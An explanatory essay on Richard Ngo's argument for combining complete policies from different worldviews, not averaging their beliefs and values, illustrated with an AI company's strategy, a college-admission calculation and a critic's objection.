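A strategy is a set of choices that are meant to work together. Suppose people with one perspective think an AI company should publish its safety methods and slow down, so that competitors can follow its example. People with another perspective think the company should keep its methods secret and speed up, so that it has a large lead when dangerous systems arrive. If the company settles each choice separately, it might keep its methods secret and slow down, which neither group supports. It would lose its lead, and its competitors would have no methods to copy.

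The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* that people often merge worldviews too early, before working out what each implies they should do. In his example, one worldview implies that a student would probably get into MIT but regret going, and another that the student would probably be rejected but would enjoy it. Suppose the first gives a 90% chance of admission and values attending at −2, the second gives 10% and +10, and applying itself has a value of −1.5. Applying isn't worthwhile under either worldview, but averaging the chances and values separately gives a 50% chance of admission and a value of +4, so applying appears to have a net gain of 0.5. This is the same mistake as averaging beliefs and values about the AI law separately.

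Ngo suggests working out a complete policy from each worldview and then combining the policies. Each worldview's influence is proportional to how useful its advice has been, and applies mostly to the decisions that are most important under that worldview. For example, if two worldviews lead to different spending plans, each plan might get half the budget. This keeps the parts of each plan together, but it works well only if half the money buys enough of what each plan needs.

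Judging worldviews by their advice instead of their predictions can change which ones seem best. An overconfident worldview may still rank the options correctly, and a rule such as "don't believe extreme claims" can be right nearly every time and still be poor advice. If someone uses the rule to reject a hundred investments of 1 unit each, and one of them would have returned 1,000, the rule is right 99 times but forgoes a net gain of 900 units. This is another reason a good forecasting record doesn't establish that someone gives good strategic advice. But Ngo accepts that advice is harder to score than predictions, because people usually see the results of only the few recommendations they follow.

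A critic of the post objected that combining policies treats worldviews as black boxes. When two worldviews that have both been right in many other areas contradict each other about AI, one of them must be wrong there, and the critic would try to find out why instead of negotiating a compromise. Ngo agreed that examining the reasoning is better when possible. He meant his proposal for cases where people have to act but lack the time or knowledge to resolve the conflict. He also pointed out that worldviews with contradictory beliefs may recommend nearly compatible policies.

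Looking for the source of the contradiction seems most valuable when the policies are incompatible. In the AI company example, the central question is whether competitors would follow a company that published its methods and slowed down. Evidence about that could show which plan to adopt in full, whereas averaging the plans would leave the question unanswered.
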